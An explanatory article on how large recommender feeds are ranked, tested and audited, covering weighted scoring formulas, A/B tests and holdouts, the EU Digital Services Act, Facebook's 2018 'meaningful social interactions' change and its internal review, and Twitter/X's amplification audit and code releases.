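# Safety review before release and independent auditing of large-scale recommender systems

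## How feeds are ranked, tested and audited

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service. It picks the posts in a Facebook or Instagram feed, the next video on TikTok or YouTube, and the "For You" posts on X (formerly Twitter). Billions of people see the results, and the companies that run these systems change them all the time. Safety review before release means checking a change for harmful effects before it reaches all users. Independent auditing means someone outside the company examines the system, usually while it is running.

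### From a pool of posts to a feed

Most large platforms rank posts in the same sequence of steps, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The system first makes a quick, rough pass to cut the pool to a few hundred candidates, because running a large model over every post on the service would take far too long. A ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it or keep watching. These recorded actions are called engagement. The system combines the estimates into a single score per post and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it filters and reorders the results, spreading out posts by the same author, mixing topics, and pushing down material that other models suspect of breaking the platform's rules.

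*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the version of X's recommender system whose code the company published in 2023. Each request for a fresh timeline gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half from accounts the user followed. A small model narrowed this pool. A larger neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the post and its author to predict replies, reposts, likes, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback.

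The step that turns predictions into a score is simple arithmetic:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Instagram Feed scores posts with a weighted sum of this kind, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) by Chen, Wang and colleagues, who built parts of the feed at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The LinkedIn feed model that served as the baseline in *From Features to Transformers* (2025) also used such a sum. Some terms use a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability.

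A feed's ranking can depend heavily on the weights given to likes and comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 0.20 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. The same user has a 0.05 chance of liking post B and a 0.03 chance of commenting on it.

| | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like worth 1, comment worth 5 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 | A |
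| Like worth 1, comment worth 30 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 | B |

The order flips once a comment is worth more than 7.5 likes, although the posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. An engineer can check a forecast against what users later did, but has no such check for a weight. Facebook's 2018 ranking change was largely a change of weights.

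A weight also doesn't always have the effect its label suggests. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 on Instagram between the predicted chance that a viewer would like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflected the viewer's habits rather than the post's appeal. For people who like posts often, the like term affects the whole feed more than its weight alone would suggest.

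Staff do not necessarily set the weights by hand. Instagram tunes its weights through automated optimisation against a few company-wide targets. Adding a term to the formula is a configuration change that, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "ships in hours and reverts as fast". This makes mistakes easy to undo, but it also means that a review before release has to deal with very frequent, small changes that launch quickly.

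### Tests on live users

The standard check on such a change is an A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users that compares a changed version of the service with the current one. Because users are assigned to versions at random, a difference between the groups beyond random noise must come from the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes industry practice, based on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

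An A/B test can detect very small effects. One of the Instagram terms that Chen and colleagues studied was approved because it increased sessions, or visits to the app, by 0.066%. Such sensitivity also brings a risk of false alarms. Their six experiments produced 270 comparisons, of which about fourteen would have looked significant by chance, so they decided in advance which metrics would count for each term. The test cannot reveal effects that nobody records. A good average can also hide bad results for a small group of users unless someone examines that group separately.

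Companies usually pair a success metric, which they hope a change will raise, with guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give an example from Spotify, the audio streaming service. A team wants people to play more minutes of music, and it uses minutes of podcasts as a guardrail to check that music is not just replacing podcasts. To pass, the test must rule out a fall in podcast minutes larger than the limit, within the margin of error. Suppose the limit is 1%. A measured fall of 0.3% with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points passes, because even the worst end of the range, a 0.7% fall, is within the limit. The same fall with a margin of 1.2 points fails, because the range includes falls of up to 1.5%. Under Spotify's rule, a change needs a gain on at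 least one success metric and a pass on every guardrail.

Other companies treat the limit more loosely. *AgentX* (2026), a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a system of AI agents that proposes changes to the feed, writes the code and runs the A/B tests. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. The system blocks changes that severely damage a guardrail metric, but it sends those that do moderate damage to human reviewers, who can approve them if the gain is large enough. The company also chooses the guardrails, and one that tracks app crashes doesn't measure whether the feed makes users unhappy.

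Staged release, or "ramping", gives a change to a growing share of users, with the option to stop or reverse it. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn did this. The small early stages limit the damage if something is badly wrong. Precise measurement comes later, ideally with half of the users on each version, because the variance of the result is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users who get the change. At 5% that variance is about five times as large as at 50%, so a small first stage can expose crashes and other gross faults but is poor at detecting subtle ones. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change that reduces revenue by 1% would go undetected in two weeks at 10% of users, while two days at 50% would reveal the loss and lose less revenue in total.

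To measure slow effects, companies keep a holdout group, a set of users who don't get a feature for a long time. LinkedIn's holdout groups typically included around 5% of users and lasted more than a month. Facebook ran a much longer experiment in which a random group of users got a feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula that push down such things as clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A test of ordinary length would have made the quality terms look bad for the business, although they benefited it in the long run.

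Most of the people whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together thought that long-run results rarely reverse short-run ones. At Netflix, a decision taken after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the participants named changes to content quality signals as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and those changes matter most to a safety review. Systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive. Holdouts also need a purpose. Xu and colleagues complained that most holdouts at LinkedIn ran for a long time and then ended without anyone learning anything. In nearly all of this work, the long-run outcome is how much people use the service, which is not the same as whether it does them good.

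### Why single posts and published code are not enough

Content moderation judges posts one at a time against a set of rules, so it can miss harm that comes from the sequence of posts and from who receives it. For example, a teenager who lingers over a video about dieting might be shown more of them, until after some weeks most of the feed is about losing weight. Every video may be within the rules, and any one of them might be harmless to watch. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) point to large user studies in which harms emerged through "patterns of exposure and interaction". Tests of single inputs and outputs could not have detected these harms.

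The scoring formula helps to explain why. It rates one post for one user at a time, and the basic sum does not account for what that user has already seen this month. If anything, past viewing raises the predicted interest in similar posts. Reordering for variety can break up a run of similar posts within a single visit, but it does not address repetition over several weeks.

Published code is not enough to explain why a feed shows someone a particular post. Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023, but Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the trained models and the data behind them were missing, because releasing either would have exposed users' private behaviour. Without them, nobody outside the company could work out why a given post reached a given person. The ranking weights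 were not in the code either, because Twitter adjusted them too often, so it had to publish them separately. Narayanan adds that data matter much more than code, since two models with different code and the same training data will generally behave more alike than two with the same code and different data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes a similar gap in X's later disclosure, which lacked the training data and the final version of the Grok model used in the feed.

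Even if an auditor had access to everything, including the models and data, the feed's behaviour would still depend on how people respond, because their responses become the next round of training data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a case from a large short-video platform. To discourage late-night use, the platform raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep, and showed them to a randomly chosen group between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the clips stopped appearing.

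Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had been underestimating viewers' appetite for celebrity videos, and supplied more of them once it had recorded responses to the clips. The increase is hard to dispute because it is a randomised result, but the mechanism is a plausible inference from viewing records. Someone who read the code before launch would have seen only a modest boost for bedtime advice, not the increase that followed.

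Test results can also become outdated as a system changes. The Instagram term that launched after a test showed a 0.066% gain in sessions had no detectable effect on sessions when Chen and colleagues measured it again eight weeks later, after the weights around it had changed. A finding that a change is harmless could presumably become outdated in the same way, so there is a good case for repeating safety checks after release.

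### Who audits, and with what evidence

Four kinds of auditor do this work, and their access differs greatly. The company's own staff can read every log and run any experiment, but their employer decides which results to act on and which to publish. A firm hired by the company also gets internal access, but for a limited time and largely under the company's guidance. Solarova and colleagues discuss the danger of "audit capture", in which an auditor comes to depend on the client's money. Regulators can demand information and impose penalties, but they need staff who can interpret the information they receive. Outside researchers, including academics, journalists and campaign groups, choose their own questions but usually have to work without internal access.

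Auditing methods fall into two broad types. In a compliance audit, an outside firm checks whether a company meets stated legal duties, mostly from documents, interviews and samples. This approach comes from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A behavioural audit tests what the recommender system does by feeding it user behaviour and recording what it recommends. The user is often an automated account, also called a sock puppet, which is a script that imitates a person.

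| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Which rules, controls and tests the company has, and who is responsible for them | What the feed shows to anyone |
| Code and settings | Which signals count, and how much, if the company includes the weights | Trained models, user data and users' reactions |
| Automated accounts | How recommendations shift when one scripted habit changes | Whether real people behave like the script |
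| Donated user data | What real people saw, sometimes over months | People who did not volunteer, and what another ranking would have shown |
| Randomised experiments | What a change in ranking causes, on the outcomes measured | Outcomes that nobody measured, and effects after the test ends |

These sources can contradict one another, which is a good reason to use more than one. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on the platform's explanations would have been misled. Automated accounts have weaknesses too, because small choices, such as account settings or session length, can change the conclusion.

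Researchers can now run some experiments on feed ranking without a platform's cooperation. They use a browser extension on a volunteer's computer to move posts up or down in a real feed as it loads. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes this method when discussing earlier work on re-ranking. The extension does not work in the platforms' phone apps, and it can only rearrange what the platform has already sent.

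### The Digital Services Act in outline

The law that has done most to turn such checks into a duty is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's rulebook for online platforms. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, or VLOPs: services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Designation is a test of size and not a finding of wrongdoing, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOP*, points out. The Commission named the first 17 such platforms in April 2023. Four articles matter most for recommender systems:

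- **Article 34 (risk assessment):** the platform must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of its service, meaning large-scale harms such as those to minors, health, elections or fundamental rights.
- **Article 35 (mitigation):** it must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it has found.
- **Article 37 (audit):** it must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
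- **Article 40 (data access):** it must give regulators, and researchers whom they have vetted, access to data for checking compliance and studying systemic risks.

A platform that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

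## Facebook's 2018 News Feed change and its internal review

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the service. The new ranking favoured what the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Facebook tested the change and judged the results itself, and for more than three years few people outside the company knew what its staff had found.

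In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents. Her lawyers gave redacted versions to Congress, and news organisations obtained those copies. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published a fraction of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, on the technology site Gizmodo. Many are posts on an internal message board where employees argued freely, so a post may record one person's opinion rather than a company decision. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on harmful content, warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that this "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread.

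### How Facebook chose the weights

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research that passively watching video was worse for well-being than contact with other people. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised users more posts that start conversations with "the people they care about".

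Facebook also had a less public motive. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found internal memos about a decline in engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible. One employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

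The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had a little over a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. Metz describes the process in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which is not what most users would mean by "meaningful".

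| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies earned 5 and others 30. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

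The points defined a company metric, and Facebook ranked the feed to maximize it, using the kind of weighted scoring formula described earlier. The same judgment about what mattered therefore determined both how Facebook ranked posts and how it measured the ranking's success. If that judgment was wrong, a rise in the metric would not reveal it.

The scale also did not account for tone. "This is a complete lie" has five different words, so it earned the same 30 points as a warm congratulation. The discount for strangers also did little to keep the feed among friends. A stranger's comment earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), nine times the basic value of a like. This weighting fits poorly with the team's own survey, in which people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many respondents also placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare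 as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

### The tests before launch

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested the scale three times at various strengths on a subset of users before launch, as was standard practice. She denied that the change was a "sea change", since the ranking already took account of likes, comments and shares. In the remarks Metz reports, she did not say whether the tests had measured any harms.

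At least one employee anticipated the problem in late 2017, asking on the message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would fill the feed with controversy. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about one political figure punching another would draw angry reactions and therefore spread further. Colleagues answered that this was possible, and that the company was working hard not to promote "engagement bait".

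Facebook could have tested this prediction before launch by comparing how much hostile material appeared in the feeds of the test and control groups, but its launch process did not require anyone to do so.

### What staff found after launch

At first the change succeeded on the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Its effect on time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note that reported a rise in time spent looking at the News Feed. These reports may have relied on different measures.

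Facebook noticed quickly when the change hurt usage. In April 2018, staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a more balanced mix of meaningful social interactions (MSI) and recommended video.

Facebook also received warnings from sources other than its metrics. In surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. He cited a list mocking white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

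BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. Facebook's researchers checked his claim and found in November 2018 that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. They found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This shows that publishers had something to gain from provocation, but it doesn't prove that angry comments cause clicks, because a provocative story could attract both.

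Political parties also said the change rewarded negative posts. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the ranking change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

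These are the parties' own estimates, and parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their tone. But they were also admitting to behaviour that reflects badly on them, and some benefited from the change. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, called the system a "hate algorithm" in an interview carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), but added that his party was "good with emotional messages".

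In the United States, senior Republicans met Facebook executives in June 2018 to object that the change was suppressing conservative content. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study by outside researchers, who followed local party pages on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had jumped on Facebook but not on Twitter, and the researchers thought the ranking change might have doubled shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones. The comparison with Twitter makes a general shift in political mood a less likely explanation, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

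Facebook's own experiments would also have been poorly suited to answering part of this question. When a party or publisher turns more hostile, it usually does so for all its followers, so both groups in an A/B test see the angrier posts and the difference between them stays small. A holdout group has the same weakness, so someone had to ask the parties to learn that they had changed their behaviour. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a guide to the leaked files by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that Facebook had a holdout group for its 2018 ranking and surveyed it.

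Facebook defended the change when the documents came out. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed out that some divisions had been growing for decades. But Facebook's staff had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded hostile posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. The company repeated in a statement to Fox Business that the goal was to improve people's experience (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

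### The dispute over reshares

The integrity team's main proposal concerned posts that spread through long chains of reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank highly for someone with little interest in it.

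Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. In April 2020, she reported that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This made engagement the guardrail metric for a safety change. The condition was hard to meet because the boost existed to produce comments and shares, and removing it would probably reduce both.

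Limiting the fix to civic and health posts also depended on recognising them automatically, and Facebook's civic classifier, the model that did this, missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Integrity staff explained the problem in Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a plan for a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The test covered 4% of users, with 3% split among three changes and 1% in a control group. One change removed the downstream boost for posts on every subject. Another slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the third pushed down posts at least two reshares from their source. Staff had already used this third measure in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and judged it effective against inflammatory content. They planned to track misinformation and inflammatory posts alongside MSI and visits to the service.

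Not everyone who cared about harmful content supported this approach. A departing employee criticised it in December 2020, in a post preserved in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*. The employee wrote the value of a post roughly like this:

value = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

"Upstream" is the predicted engagement of the user who sees the post, and "downstream" is the predicted engagement of people further along. An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁ for a post that looks harmful, whereas the reshare proposal lowered γ₂. The employee argued that this was inefficient because, for the same amount of engagement, it would leave more harmful content in the feed than demoting the harmful posts themselves.

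The argument depends on how well Facebook could identify those posts. Targeted demotion was the better tool if its classifiers worked well, but the case for a rule that applied to everything was stronger in countries where they missed much of the worst material. The employee, who admitted not having followed the discussion closely, also raised a problem that would affect either method. Facebook still judged teams' experiments on total engagement, including downstream engagement, so an engineer who found a new signal that happened to bring back the suppressed clickbait would see good results and launch it.

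In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### The angry reaction

Facebook moved in smaller steps on the emoji reactions.

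| Date | Weight of "angry" (a like is 1) |
|---|---|
| Launch in early 2018 | 5 |
| By December 2019 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 |
| From about October 2020 | 0 |

In April 2019 an employee wrote that political figures were exploiting angry reactions, though colleagues agreed that there was little proof yet. By November researchers had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on misinformation and toxic posts than on other civic and health content. Even so, the cut in early 2020 treated all the emojis alike. One researcher explained that the company was wary of valuing some emotions more than others.

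By July 2020 staff were proposing to weight the emoji reactions separately. They considered a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. In September Facebook approved weights of 0 for "angry", 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sad", and 2 for "love" and "care".

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that, after the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on the service did not fall. So at least this safety change seems to have reduced engagement little, if at all. The change came almost three years after the employee's question about coffee, whereas the loss of Android users in India had led to a new strategy within months. Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that the company continually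 updates the formula in response to research and user feedback.

### Who can stop a launch

The way large platforms decide what to launch helps explain the delay. A product team typically starts with a target, such as a 5% rise in time spent over six months, and looks for changes that will meet it. Metrics for growth and revenue already exist, while measures of harm are usually developed later. After years of tuning for engagement, a feed has few easy gains left, so most safety changes will appear to make it worse.

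A more cautious process would check for harm before any user saw the change. Engineers can rank the same posts under the old and new systems and count how many low-quality posts rank higher under the new one. Human raters can then compare the two feeds side by side. The change would move to a live test on perhaps 1% of users only if both checks went well. In that test, engineers would track measures including user reports, survey answers and exposure to probable violations.

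Even a live test can miss rare harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the rules, and a change raises this to 6. If reviewers label 10,000 views from users with the change and 10,000 from users without it, they should expect to find about six such views in the first group and five in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need to label roughly 440,000 views per group for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

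The company can check whether its ranking helps harmful posts spread without running an experiment, which takes more work. When moderators confirm that a post was harmful, the company can look up the score its ranking models gave the post at the time. If harmful posts consistently score above average, the ranking is helping them spread.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as the choice of metrics. According to the December 2020 note in the Facebook file, staff from Public Policy, the department that deals with governments, reviewed significant News Feed launches and often blocked changes that would hurt politically sensitive accounts. The note describes a set of changes to group recommendations that was vetoed in July 2020 because a drop in distribution might lead to accusations of bias during the US election. One colleague replied that Facebook was already removing too much speech,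 and another thought the note was probably right but feared its advice could endanger the company.

Facebook has denied shelving finished News Feed changes because of how they might affect "any one political party". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin dispute this in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, citing internal documents. The denial is also narrow, because it would still be true if the company had blocked changes that would upset politicians of every party.

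Some of these matters have reached regulators and courts, mostly as allegations. Gizmodo reported that Haugen's lawyers, in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Zuckerberg of misleading investors in 2018 when he said that Facebook would put meaningful interactions ahead of engagement. School districts are also suing Meta, as the company is now called. In a federal court brief that became public in November 2025, they allege that people who gave up Facebook for a week in a 2020 study known as Project Mercury reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the research. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The districts also allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features that might have hurt growth. The brief draws on Meta's internal documents, but its claims are the districts' allegations, not a court's findings.

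Facebook's staff were good at finding problems. They traced the spread of false content to a particular part of the ranking, and they learned from political parties about effects that no A/B test would have shown. But their findings were only advisory. No law on feed ranking required Facebook to look for such harms before launch, correct them within a set time or tell anyone outside the company, so executives could decide how much engagement to give up for a fix.

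## Twitter and X: an internal audit, published code and outside experiments

Facebook's findings about its own ranking were leaked, but Twitter published an internal study of its feed in 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X. Under Musk, the company released much of the feed's code. Outside researchers have also run experiments on the feed without the company's help.

### A control group that never got the ranking

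Until 2016, Twitter's home timeline showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. When the company introduced machine-learned ranking that year, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed. This holdout group gave Twitter a baseline for improving its ranking, and the company compared it with another random 4% of accounts that got the ranked feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used the same groups for an audit, measuring how many more people politicians' posts reached when Twitter ranked the feed. The team consisted of Twitter staff and academics, one of whom was a paid consultant to the company.

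For each day and country, they calculated an amplification ratio for a set of posts:

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the posts that day, and C is the same count for the chronological group. The 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large, and the added constants prevent division by zero. A person "saw" a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If 1,200 people in the ranked group and 200 in the chronological group saw a party's posts, the result is 1,201/804 − 1, or about 49%. A result of 0% means equal reach in both groups, and 100% means double the reach in the ranked group.

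The team applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and mid-August 2020. Every party had a positive ratio, in some cases above 200%. That alone doesn't show favouritism, because the ranked feed also carried posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and its users probably scrolled for longer, so most political posts would have reached more people. The differences between parties are more informative. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left.

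| Country | Main party of the left | Main party of the right |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

These two countries had the widest gaps. The United States, Japan, France and Spain had smaller gaps in the same direction, and the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Leaving out senior members of government changed the results little, and governing parties had no consistent advantage. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about ranked feeds.

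The right's advantage disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. This can happen because the ratio is based on the number of people reached, and politicians from the same party share followers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two groups are of equal size and each party has two politicians. Each politician reaches 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked feed.

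| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Both reach the same 100 people | They reach 200 different people |
| Ranked feed | They reach 400 different people | They reach 400 different people |
| Amplification of each politician | 100% | 100% |
| Amplification of the party | 300% | 100% |

The study therefore found that ranking increased the combined audience of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing parties, but it did not find that a typical conservative politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

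Huszár and colleagues also examined about 100 million tweets linking to news articles in the United States. Using one company's media bias ratings, they found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing partisan outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. The results differed somewhat with a second company's ratings, mainly because the companies disagreed about which outlets were on the left.

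The researchers could not say why the parties differed. They suggested that parties use Twitter in different ways, and left the question to later work. Their comparison probably understated the differences, because people on the chronological feed still saw posts that ranked-feed users had shared. Twitter also weakened the comparison by repeatedly changing the ranking, partly in response to the experiment.

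The study was more independent than the work of Facebook's staff, but Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper. None asked for changes. Twitter could have refused publication, although the researchers knew of no case in which it had. Earlier comments from colleagues had improved the paper. The policy team pushed for more countries, and others questioned the reliance on a single set of media ratings.

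An amplification figure also depends on its baseline. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapted the ratio for automated accounts on X during that year's US presidential election. It compared how often an author appeared in the feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning accounts with how often the same author appeared in the feeds of politically balanced accounts. A positive figure in that study means that the feed tailored exposure to political leaning, but it does not show whether the author got more exposure than in a chronological feed.

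### The 2023 code release

Twitter released its ranking code on 31 March 2023 and, in a blog post about the release, gave its goal as "full transparency". Readers quickly found labels in the code such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican", which some took as evidence of favouritism. Anil Dash, head of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the labels probably had a boring explanation, but he criticised the release itself as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code).

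The weights were more useful. An analysis by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) reported that a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted retweets or 54 predicted likes. The code also confirmed Musk's earlier announcement that paying subscribers got a boost.

But the published code was not enough to answer the question that Huszár and colleagues had left open. One party could easily gain an advantage because its posts draw more replies, but whether this happened depended on the unpublished models and on users' behaviour.

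### The Grok-based system

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new ranking system within a week and update it every four weeks, with notes for developers. PPC Land reports that the code appeared on 20 January. The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and X adapted it from xAI's Grok-1. It predicts 15 possible reactions to each post, from liking it to reporting it, based on the user's recent engagement.

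X (2026) wrote in the documentation for the May version that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". This makes the system simpler to describe but harder to audit from its code, because the order of posts depends more on the trained model and less on rules that someone can read. The documentation gave the scoring formula without the values of its weights, and the trained model released with it was a miniature version with two layers.

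A much fuller release followed on 13 August, which Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes in detail.

| | Twitter, March 2023 | X, May 2026 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Much of the ranking code | Core ranking code | Code used to train and run the live system, with its content filters |
| Weights in the formula | Published separately | Missing | Included |
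| Trained ranking model | Missing | Miniature version | Training code and reduced configurations |
| User data | Missing | Missing | Synthetic data only |

The August weights showed what X wanted from a post:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply or quote | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
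| Report | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so reports need a large weight to have any effect. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts only 0.0023.

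Outsiders also learned that X can leave posts with certain spam or safety labels visible to the author's followers but stop recommending them to everyone else. This helps explain why some users still get responses from their usual audience but stop reaching new readers. X began testing a tool called "Under the Hood" that gives some users a summary of the labels on their account and posts.

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*. Some researchers, whom X did not name, had seen the code before its release. Outsiders can now train a small version of the system, but a model trained on synthetic data contains no information about how X's real users behave, so it cannot show which posts the live feed ranks higher.

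The published settings also go out of date. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the December 2026 release, found that the weight for "not interested" had changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. Relative to a like, the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79, because the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Mick also found code that removes the reply points from posts that fish for replies. The last switch needed to activate it was not public, but he guessed that it was on. More changes are likely, since IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post.

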